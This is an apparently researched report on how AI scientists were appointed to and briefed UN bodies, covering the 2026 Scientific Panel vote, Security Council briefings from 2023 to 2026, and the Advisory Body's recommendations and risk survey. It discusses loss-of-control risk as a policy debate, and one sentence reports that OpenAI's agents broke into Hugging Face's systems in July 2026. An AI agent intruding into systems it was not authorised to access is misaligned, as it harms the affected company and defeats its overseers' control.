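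The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN entities reviewed the applications, which Guterres named in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's science and culture organisation UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. He called their review independent. This is a bit generous, because Amandeep Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology, heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Gill had also sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, and he now coordinates its secretariat.

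On 4 February 2026 Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 19 women and 21 men. Gill told journalists that the UN had chosen them for their globally recognised expertise and had also considered geography and gender (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*).

The Assembly voted eight days later, on 12 February. It often approves appointments without a vote, and did so for two other posts at the same meeting, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

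The United States objected mainly to having a UN panel at all. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating both pass without a vote. AP (2026) reports that the United States also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had picked the members.

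The complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN published its criteria, the dates of the call, the number of applications and the final 40 names. But it has not explained in its FAQ how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40. Its list of members also does not show which of them had a government's backing, which would be useful to know because the resolution gave government nominations special weight. Still, a country that opposes any UN role in AI governance would probably have voted no even if the selection had been fully open.

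Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative expressed "serious reservations" about him and said that his links to Russian institutions, including a managing role at a state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN lists Neznamov as managing director of human-centred AI at the bank, Sberbank, and as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine registered its objection by abstaining on the whole list.

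Britain voted in favour and asked the new members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish the procedures. Britain had published such rules for the Report two years earlier. Mexico praised the balance of the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. China wanted the Panel to put capacity-building in developing countries at the centre of its work.

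Governments had no part in choosing the co-chairs, whereas they elect the chair of the IPCC. The resolution left the choice to the members and required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa at their first meeting, held online on 3 March. The FAQ doesn't give the vote count or list other candidates. The members had been in post for 19 days and many can hardly have known one another, so fame probably helped, and Bengio and Ressa were easily the best known.

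### Who got the seats

The two UN bodies are similar in size and regional balance, but their members do very different jobs. The table counts the people named in the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) and its list of Panel members. Regions follow the UN's electoral groups, in which "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye.

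| Measure | Category | Advisory Body (39) | UN Panel (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Western Europe and others | 14 | 15 |
| | Asia-Pacific | 11 | 10 |
| | Africa | 6 | 8 |
| | Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 4 |
| | Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 |
| | UN envoy, no country listed | 1 | 0 |
| Main employer | Universities and academic institutes | 15 | 28 |
| | Companies | 6 | 7 |
| | Governments, parliaments, courts and the UN | 10 | 0 |
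| | State research laboratories | 0 | 3 |
| | Charities, media, health bodies and independents | 8 | 2 |
| Field | Computing, AI and engineering | 14 | 33 |
| | Physics and medicine | 1 | 3 |
| | Law, policy, ethics, social science and media | 24 | 4 |

The lists often give a person's post but not their discipline, so the rows on field involve some judgement, and a few people could reasonably be classified differently. That would not much affect the large contrast between the two bodies. The Advisory Body had ministers from Spain and the United Arab Emirates, and well under half its members came from computing. Most Panel members are academic computer scientists, and none has a government office as a main job. This fits their mandates, because the Advisory Body had to recommend policy and the Panel may only assess evidence.

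The regional figures for both bodies are based on nationality, but AI researchers often move between countries. Four of the Panel's eight African members work at universities in Europe or North America. The two-person limit allows only two Americans, but at least seven members have made their careers at institutions in the United States, including a Senegalese and a Latvian who both teach at Princeton.

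Company employees were also counted by nationality, not by where their employers are based. On the Advisory Body, the Google executive counted for Zimbabwe, the OpenAI executive for Albania and the Microsoft executive for New Zealand. On the Panel, none of the four people employed by large American technology groups is American. These appointments broke no rules, and a Zimbabwean at Google may well bring a perspective that his American colleagues lack. But the Panel members' employers are less geographically spread out than their 37 nationalities might suggest.

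The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no salary, which may also have shaped the Panel's membership. Without a salary, members need an employer who will let them do the work, and 35 of the 40 work for a university or a company. Three years of unpaid drafting would be harder for a researcher at a poorly funded institution or someone who lives on consulting fees.

The UN could have kept company employees out. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The Secretary-General would still have proposed the names, but a council of 40 states would have approved them. The ban on direct ties would have kept the seven company employees off the main committee, and the three members from state laboratories would have been doubtful candidates. Each working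 group could have included up to three people with industry ties. The plan would have removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also have lost people with inside knowledge of the newest models. Critics have since questioned the Panel's independence for other reasons.

### Merit, balance or agreement

A government or the UN might have chosen experts for their merit, for geographical balance or because they agreed with its policy. These reasons could all have played a part, but each would lead to a different list of experts.

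The UN Panel includes some of the world's leading AI researchers, such as Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, who helped to found the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. But it also has four assistant professors, a junior rank in universities, and only two people each from the United States and China, the countries with the most AI research. So it seems that candidates had to be clearly good, and that other criteria decided among those who were. Nobody outside the UN can check how high that standard was without knowing who else applied.

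Geographical balance is the best-supported explanation, because both UN bodies published it as a requirement. The Panel's nationality limit very likely kept out some strong American and Chinese candidates. The Panel was only partly balanced, however. Western countries make up about 15% of the UN's members but supplied 15 of the 40 panellists (37.5%), while Africa has 54 of the 193 member states (more than a quarter) but supplied a fifth of the panellists. Balance also does little to explain why one Kenyan or Brazilian was chosen over another, and it can't explain Britain's appointment of Bengio at all.

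Britain's choice of Bengio is the best evidence that governments picked experts who shared their views. The government had built a summit around the dangers of frontier AI, and it then appointed a signatory of the extinction statement rather than LeCun. But Bengio's citations and earlier committee work could explain the choice just as well, and establishing the motive would require internal papers, ideally a shortlist with reasons. When the government announced Bengio as chair, it also limited the Report to the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and ruled out policy recommendations. Those limits may have served its policy more than having a chair who agreed with it.

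Yi Zeng's career is the best evidence that governments and the UN did not always choose experts because they agreed with them. Within about a year, the British presidency brought him to the Security Council, Guterres put him on the Advisory Body, and Beijing nominated him to the Report's advisory panel. Britain, the UN and China have different policies on AI, but all three needed a respected Chinese researcher whom foreigners already knew, and each appointment made him better known.

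Bengio's appointments also built on one another. Guterres chose him for the Scientific Advisory Board, and Britain cited that membership when it made him chair of the Report. By the time he applied to the Panel, he had led an international assessment for two years. Ravindran was India's nominee on the Report before joining the UN Panel, and Sony's Hiroaki Kitano served on the Advisory Body before taking Japan's seat on the Report. Officials take very little risk when they pick someone another institution has already vetted, and they do not need to share that person's opinions. But earlier service did not guarantee a seat on the UN Panel. None of the Advisory Body's 39 members is on it, perhaps because the Panel wanted scientists or because few of them applied.

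## AI researchers before the UN Security Council, 2023–2026

Between July 2023 and September 2026, AI researchers and company heads briefed the Security Council at four meetings on AI, and members most often responded by thanking them. Outside experts brief the Council before its members speak, but ministries usually draft the members' statements in advance, so a delegate who uses the same phrase as a scientist may not have taken it from that scientist. A direct reply to something a briefer has just said is better evidence of influence, but it is rare.

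### July 2023: Jack Clark and Yi Zeng

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, according to What's In Blue's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview from the research group Security Council Report. The UN Security Council's official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the two outside briefers.

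Clark mainly argued that governments could not leave AI development to companies like his own. He worried about misuse, because a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. He also worried that AI systems behave unpredictably, and compared making them to building engines without understanding combustion. He wanted governments to invest in ways to test what AI systems can do and how they fail. He said there were no agreed standards for such tests, so companies knew far more about their products than governments did. He warned against grand policies that were not based on measurements, and did not ask for a treaty or a UN agency.

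Zeng went much further, saying that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term because nobody had found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He also said that existing AI was not truly intelligent and had no real understanding. These claims are consistent, since on his account a machine could cause death without knowing what death is. In the longer term, he said, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and finding one might take decades. He wanted humans to keep control of all AI-enabled weapons and to make every final decision on using nuclear ones. He made a modest suggestion for the Council itself, a working group on AI, peace and security in which experts would advise the members.

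None of the 15 members endorsed the working group. A few mentioned extinction or loss of control. Mozambique said that if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, countries should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. Ecuador raised the problem of alignment, which is how to make sure AI serves people rather than destroying them. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not run away from people "like a wild horse" and that humans must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. Albania's ambassador described those who warned of a threat to civilisation as "more alarmist", though he accepted that even the engineers who design AI models often don't fully understand their outputs. The American and French speakers discussed disinformation, cyberattacks and military uses, but not extinction.

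Switzerland's representative showed most clearly that she had listened to Clark and Zeng. She credited Clark with explaining why governments, companies and researchers needed a common framework, then switched from French to English to quote Zeng's line that AI should never pretend to be human.

Brazil and Ghana doubted that the Security Council was the right venue. Brazil's ambassador said it was premature to see AI mainly as a security matter, and that the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, was the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership to lead.

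Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, used the briefers' uncertainty to argue against the meeting. He had gathered from them that far more was still unknown than known, and he concluded that experts should spend years assessing the risks in specialised bodies. Clark had cited the same uncertainty as a reason for governments to start testing soon. Polyanskiy also said he had asked an AI whether AI threatened international peace. It listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but he said its answer supported Russia's view that the connection was somewhat artificial.

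The meeting closed after a little over two hours, without a vote or an agreed text.

### December 2024: Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li

On 19 December 2024 the Council heard a much more reassuring account from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the meeting, which What's In Blue's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described as one of the signature events of the US presidency of the Council.

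LeCun told the Council there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed any existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said current systems could not really reason or plan. He expected AI to surpass human intellect eventually, probably over the next decade or two, but said these systems "will do our bidding and remain under our control". He compared the guardrails that would shape their behaviour to human laws that nobody could break.

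LeCun and the scientists who warn of extinction agree that machines may become more intelligent than people within decades, but disagree about whether people will still be in charge. LeCun did not tell the Council how to build guardrails that a more intelligent system could not get around, a problem that Zeng had thought might take decades to solve.

He asked governments to support open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He wanted them to help collect cultural material in all languages, provide supercomputers in several regions and train a free, universal model on those machines. He also asked them to harmonise their rules so that regulation did not hinder open models. Much of his speech promoted Llama, Meta's own family of open models, which he said people had downloaded 650 million times.

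Li was more even-handed about benefits and risks. She named algorithmic bias, disinformation and misuse as the main dangers and said researchers still had much to learn about their scale. She thought a few countries and large companies dominated AI because of the computing power and data it required. She asked governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it, and proposed a multilateral research institute that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development.

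Blinken called LeCun's briefing thoughtful, but his own speech fitted poorly with it. He warned that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive, that repressive governments were using it to track dissidents, and that malfunctioning weapons might start a conflict by accident. He did not repeat LeCun's comparison with search engines and textbooks or discuss Li's institute. LeCun's only request about regulation had been that it not hinder open models, whereas Blinken said the Council should use its collective power to help set, update and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI.

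Other members also kept mostly to subjects they already cared about. Ecuador wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons and liked the idea of a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. Mozambique asked for binding standards on AI in armed conflict and for help with technology and training. The request for help fits Li's argument about access, but Mozambique had asked for much the same at the 2023 meeting, before she spoke. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, called both briefings insightful.

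Blinken also reported that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed in November that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zeng had asked for exactly this 16 months earlier, but so had Secretary-General António Guterres at the same 2023 meeting. Both governments also had strong reasons to want it, so the match is poor evidence that Zeng persuaded anyone.

### September 2025: Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi

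South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the open debate on 24 September 2025, in which countries outside the Council could also speak. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript that gives Bengio's name as "Joshua Vencio", so quotations from it may be slightly inaccurate.

Bengio told the Council that if past trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most mental tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Yet scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. He then cited three risks from the Report. AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few hands. It could help malicious actors with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. And people could lose control of it, perhaps to the point where it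 would "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked the Council to plan for this even if the probability was small.

He asked governments to pay for much more research on trustworthy AI and to insist on seeing what companies were doing. He also asked them to support technology for verifying agreements, because countries that don't trust each other will want proof that others are complying. Finally, he mentioned the call for international red lines that he and about 200 others had launched that week.

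Bengio spoke partly as chair of the Report, which is not allowed to recommend policies, and partly as a campaigner. He moved from the Report's findings to his non-profit, LawZero, and then to the red lines with little break between them. He did introduce his most alarming sentence with "I believe", from which a careful listener could have inferred that he was now giving his own opinion.

Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a case closer to Li's and did not discuss loss of control. She said that AI research had converged on building ever larger models, which only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford. She wanted smaller systems that learn from less data, and systems that work well in more languages and cultures. She asked governments to fund risky research that markets would neglect, provide shared public data and computing power, and support training for researchers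 across borders.

Choi's concerns were much more popular with the African members than Bengio's were. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected that a few countries and companies held so much power. They would very probably have made these points without Choi, but she gave them the support of a scientist from a leading American university.

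Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, showed most clearly that she had been listening. At the end of her speech she cited remarks on transparency and trust between countries by a speaker she called "Professor", and agreed that nobody could supervise AI systems without transparent algorithms. Slovenia also asked the Secretary-General for regular briefings on AI and said it would consider concrete action by the Council. Panama's foreign minister called for independent audits of AI systems, which would give governments some of the visibility that Bengio wanted.

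Lee quoted Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, though Hinton was not there. Lee said the cub might grow up to devour people or become a beloved companion like the tiger in the film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He also warned of a dystopian future if AI escaped human control, though the dangers he then listed were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks.

Bengio's point about control also received less attention in accounts of the debate. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a summary from a civil-society project, includes his statement that scientists cannot guarantee safe behaviour. Of the three risks, it mentions misuse and the concentration of power but leaves out the loss of human control.

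### September 2026: the company heads

France held the Council presidency a year later (United Nations, *Press Conference*, 2026). On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio briefed the Council. Only Bengio had also briefed at an earlier meeting. According to the Associated Press, the heads of AI firms told the Council that AI could be a risk to everyone.

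In both 2023 and 2024, the Council heard one person from a company and one academic, although LeCun was also a professor at New York University. It heard two academics in 2025, and three of the four briefers in 2026 ran companies. Zeng is the only one of the nine briefers who worked in China, and every later briefer has worked for a university or company based in North America.

The change had some advantages. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that July, so the Council had invited the heads of both companies, who could answer questions about the break-in that an academic could not. Clark had warned in 2023 that companies knew more than governments did, and inviting company heads is one way to narrow that gap. But the Council then depends on what they choose to disclose, and they have commercial interests in how governments respond.

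### Loss of control and "human control"

The briefers differed widely on whether people could lose control of AI. Zeng said in 2023 that losing control could lead to human extinction, while LeCun said in 2024 that people would stay in charge. Bengio raised the danger again in 2025, but more cautiously. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but in the Council he spoke of a risk to "humanity as a whole" and did not use the word "extinction". Clark, Li and Choi did not raise the possibility of a permanent loss of control. By 2026 company heads were also telling the Council that AI could endanger everyone.

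Diplomats often talked about "human control" too, but they usually meant control over weapons, so they sounded closer to Zeng and Bengio than they were. Guterres has asked repeatedly for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and many members support him. An army can meet that demand if it chooses to, for example by designing a drone that fires only when a person gives the order. Bengio was worried about systems that people want to control and can't, a problem that even a fully successful treaty on autonomous weapons could leave unsolved.

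The same substitution appears in the United Nations' press summary of the 2025 debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Its opening lines link the existential threat to people misusing or weaponizing AI.

### One claim and five permanent members

Bengio said that scientists do not know how to reliably control the most advanced AI, and that more capable systems could therefore escape human control permanently. This claim is a good test of whether Council members took up what scientists told them, because he stated it plainly and all five permanent members spoke after him.

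| Permanent member | What its speaker said in September 2025 | Response to Bengio's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Superintelligence is coming and the answer is resilience | Praised Bengio's work but left the claim out |
| China | AI must remain under human control | Shared the aim, as it had in 2023 |
| United States | Fixation on "so-called existential risk" endangers progress | Rejected it |
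| Russia | Nobody fully understands the risks, and an AI race could threaten humanity's future | Came close to it, but disputed the Council's role |
| France | No autonomous weapon should decide on life and death without human control | Discussed control only over weapons |

Britain had the closest ties to Bengio, since it had appointed him to chair the Report and hosted its secretariat. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, mentioned the Report and its chair with pride. But he described superintelligence as able to "act on our behalf", which assumes that it will do what people want. Bengio had just said that nobody knew how to ensure this. The risks Lammy named were miscalculation, unintended escalation and chatbots that stir up conflict.

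China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, was closer to Bengio's position. He said in a single sentence that it was essential to keep AI under human control and to prevent autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. China had already asked in 2023, in more vivid language, for measures to prevent risks beyond human control, so Bengio did not create its view, though he may have confirmed it.

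Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, spoke for the United States. He thanked Bengio by name, then said the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Nine months earlier, Blinken had wanted the Council to help enforce norms. Kratsios sounded much more like LeCun than Blinken had, even though Blinken's government had invited LeCun. The change of president explains this shift better than anything LeCun said.

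Russia's position had also moved since 2023, when Polyanskiy considered the link between AI and security artificial. Its representative now said that AI could affect the stability of the whole system of international relations. He warned that a race to develop a "still unknown and uncontrolled technology" could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk. But he did not think that AI in general clearly fit the Council's mandate, and he complained that Western states had too many seats on the Council. Two years of news about AI seem a more likely cause of Russia's change of tone than Bengio, though he might have had some part in it.

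France thanked the briefers, supported the new UN Panel and repeated its long-standing position on autonomous weapons.

Bengio does not seem to have changed any of these governments' minds. None of the five supported his call for international red lines or mentioned the verification technology he wanted, which would make an agreement enforceable. Only Russia and China said anything close to his claim, and both had their own reasons for saying it.

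### Why a briefing binds nobody

Council members rarely object to the president's plans for a briefing, so a briefing can put a subject before the Council, and members can then return to it. Switzerland held an informal meeting on AI in May 2024, and Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025. The scientists did not introduce the subject, however, since China had organised an informal meeting on emerging technologies, including AI, in 2021.

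Getting the Security Council to make a decision on AI is much harder than getting it to discuss the subject. The meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 led to no resolution or presidential statement endorsing the briefers' proposals, and none seems to have followed the 2026 meeting. South Korea had not sought a decision from its debate, which according to the United Nations was meant to foster a "shared understanding" and reaffirm the importance of international cooperation.

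A resolution on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes and no veto. A presidential statement is weaker and involves no vote, but all 15 members must agree to it, so even a non-permanent member can block one. Sponsors who expect a veto often don't put a draft forward, or remove whatever the objecting country dislikes.

If South Korea had turned Bengio's requests into a draft resolution, the text would have set red lines for AI and required countries to let inspectors verify compliance. Given the positions stated that day, the United States would almost certainly have vetoed it as central control by an international body. Russia might well have vetoed it too, on the ground that the Council should not decide the matter. A veto from either country would have blocked the resolution, even if the other 13 members had supported it.

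The veto is a particular obstacle for AI because the United States and China, which have the leading developers, are permanent members and can block any binding Council rule on their own companies. Switzerland pointed out in 2024 that the countries at the forefront of AI were on the Council and said this gave them a special responsibility.

Governments have done more on AI through the General Assembly than through the Security Council, as Brazil and Ghana had preferred. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one introduced by the United States and the other by China. It also set up the UN Panel, which world leaders had committed to when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Guterres told the Council that his Advisory Body had laid the foundation for the Compact. He was already assembling that body when Clark and Zeng spoke to the Council in 2023,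 so their briefings did not prompt it.

The Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations, but no country can veto them. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members and was outvoted. In the Security Council, its vote alone would have blocked a resolution.

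## Scientists on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

The 39 members of the Advisory Body made seven recommendations, and the first was for a scientific panel on AI. Governments took up that idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but changed the panel's design considerably over the next 11 months.

### Mandate and method

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, includes the body's terms of reference in an annex. Guterres asked the members for two reports on how to govern AI internationally. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse the options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". But he also told the members to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which left little room for an agency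 with real power over companies.

When Guterres launched the body, the UN said it would focus on building a global scientific consensus on AI's risks, The Tribune reported. The members did not produce one and instead recommended that a different body do so.

The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company. Both had long experience in technology and, like all members, served in a personal capacity.

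The Advisory Body's members met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and held more than a hundred online discussions. More than 500 outside experts joined "deep dives" on subjects such as education, health and data, and over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written comments. Three of the sessions dealt with peace and security, but none had loss of control as its title.

The interim report of December 2023 set out principles for governing AI and the functions that international institutions might need to perform. The final report followed on 19 September 2024, according to *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), a review by Global Partners Digital, a civil-society group that had supported the members' work. The members described the final report as a "majority consensus". None of them had to endorse every point, and they did not say who disagreed with what.

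### What the scientists contributed

Eight of the body's 39 members worked mainly as academic researchers in computing, AI or engineering, judging by the posts listed in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. They included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Yi Zeng, who had already briefed the Security Council. A few others had technical backgrounds but were not mainly academic researchers. Hiroaki Kitano and Mira Murati were the chief technology officers of Sony and OpenAI, and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim combined a university post in computer science with a seat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council.

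Most of the other members were officials, executives, lawyers, campaigners or scholars in other fields. Omar Sultan Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Jimena Viveros advised a Mexican supreme court judge. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, had trained as a lawyer. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar, taught ethics in Rome.

It is very hard to show what the eight researchers added, because the members published the text jointly and did not say who wrote each passage. They wrote, for example, that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. A computer scientist may have supplied that sentence, but Jack Clark had said something similar to the Security Council a year earlier, and a well-briefed official could have written it. In the most technical passage, the members treat openness in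 AI models as a matter of degree, but they drew on published papers and outside experts for that passage.

The extinction claim is a better test, because Zeng had presented it to the Security Council three months before he joined the advisory body. The members did not adopt it. They wrote that in their consultations they had met people wary of "division and unemployment, and even extinction", and cited the 2023 extinction statement in a footnote, but did not indicate that one of them shared this fear. They also wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks. Zeng may have accepted this as a fair compromise, or the others may have overruled him.

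Yoshua Bengio sat on the Secretary-General's separate Scientific Advisory Board, not the Advisory Body. The Advisory Body consulted that board on 8 January 2024 and Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, on 14 February. So he probably had a chance to give his views, but the list of consultations gives only dates and places.

### The survey of experts

In May 2024 Amandeep Gill's technology office at the UN surveyed experts on AI risks for the Advisory Body. It invited people from its own network and the members' networks, then used referrals to reach regions with few respondents. Between 13 and 25 May, 348 people from 68 countries replied. Half of the respondents came from the UN's Western group of countries.

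Respondents rated their concern that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They gave an overall rating and one for each of 14 areas, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). For the overall rating, 71% chose 4 or 5. The table shows the six areas that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
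|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others outside government | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
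| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The survey asked only about the next 18 months, so someone who expected loss of control in ten years could have given a low score and still been very worried. For such a short period, 42% is rather high, though a minister could misread it as evidence that experts worry little about loss of control.

The answers also suggest that loss of control is not mainly a worry of rich countries. Respondents from outside the Western group gave unintended autonomous actions an average score of 3.28, compared with 2.95 from those within it, one of the larger regional gaps in the survey. But the question also covered deceptive and manipulative systems, so some respondents who gave high scores may not have been thinking of machines that escape human control.

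Only 127 of the 348 respondents said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI, but they were about as concerned overall as the others (3.95 against 4.00). The sample is a more serious weakness, because people in the networks of a UN technology office may well worry about AI more than other experts do. The members called the sample strong and balanced, and it was balanced by region and gender, but the percentages describe the people who replied, not AI experts in general.

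### From a recommendation to resolution 79/325

The Advisory Body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 experts who would assess existing research and would not have to do their own. They would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. They would also write quarterly digests on how AI could help sustainable development, and special reports when new risks emerged. The Advisory Body cited the IPCC as one precedent but advised against copying it or any other existing panel.

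Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. They must have negotiated most of the Compact before they could read the report. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the UN Panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation, which somewhat overstates the recommendation's role. The members could still have influenced the Compact through their interim report and briefings to governments, which began in January 2024.

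In the Compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, which matched the Advisory Body's first two recommendations, but they left the details for later. According to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and other interested groups on 18 February.

The first full draft of the resolution, dated 19 March, set out a more political structure than the Advisory Body had proposed. According to Morse and colleagues, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect a separate advisory committee of 40 people. By August, the resolution no longer included the committee.

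| | Advisory Body, September 2024 | First full draft, March 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30–50 members | 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 | 40 members |
| Selection | From nominations by governments and by the candidates themselves | Secretary-General appoints the experts, Assembly elects the committee | Secretary-General recommends, Assembly appoints |
| Chairs | Not specified | Two, appointed by the Secretary-General | Two, elected by the members |
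| Outputs | Annual report, quarterly digests, special reports on new risks | Annual report and other timely outputs | Annual report and optional thematic briefs |

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, helps to explain the changes. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, and governments also wanted to limit UN staff to administrative and logistical support.

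In Oweke's account, governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed rules. A plenary of governments decides the IPCC's procedures, but the UN Panel has no plenary and must write its own procedures. This gives its scientists unusual freedom but leaves them without agreed rules to cite if a government attacks their methods.

The panel's scope narrowed during the talks, most visibly on military AI. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly draft, negotiators mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact. In the third, released on 24 June according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, they wrote that the resolution itself did not cover military uses. The fourth, dated 17 July, limited both the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. Under that wording, the panel could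 not assess the use of AI in armed conflict, which was the second-greatest worry in the Advisory Body's survey.

The mandate also changed in smaller ways. The Advisory Body had wanted a survey of AI's capabilities as well as its risks, and the March draft included capabilities. The mandate quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* omits them, covering research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The omission may matter little, since assessing a system's risks requires asking what it can do. The same article describes the Global Dialogue as annual, whereas the Advisory Body had proposed two meetings a year.

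Governments weakened the proposal by narrowing its scope and cutting its regular outputs, but they also rejected an elected committee that could have politicised the panel's work, and they let the experts choose their own chairs.

### The agency that the members did not propose

The members decided not to recommend an international AI agency, although Guterres had invited them to say what one might look like. They gave two main reasons: nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The second reason, unlike the first, is a political forecast rather than a judgement about AI, and the officials on the body were probably better placed to make it than the computer scientists.

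They also examined the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and states control much of the material. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and noted that private companies hold much of the most powerful AI, all of which would make inspection much harder.

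The advisory body did not rule out an AI agency. It said one might become necessary if developers were likely to build uncontrollable systems, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. It also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, which is difficult to reconcile with waiting for signs of superintelligence before creating an agency. Its answer was to have experts keep watch, with the scientific panel commissioning research on when an agency would be needed. That could work only if the panel gave early warning and governments then set up an agency quickly. The panel's own members were not appointed until almost 17 months after the final report.

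### Dilution and legitimacy

One criticism of the Advisory Body is that a text acceptable to most of 39 ministers, executives, lawyers and scientists inevitably dilutes the scientists' views. Its treatment of extinction supports this. The text merged Zeng's view into a sentence about people the members had met, and a scientist who thought the danger exaggerated would have found it no easier to put that on record. The Report's rules, by contrast, let a government's nominee record disagreement in a footnote. The Advisory Body could have allowed such footnotes and still kept its majority.

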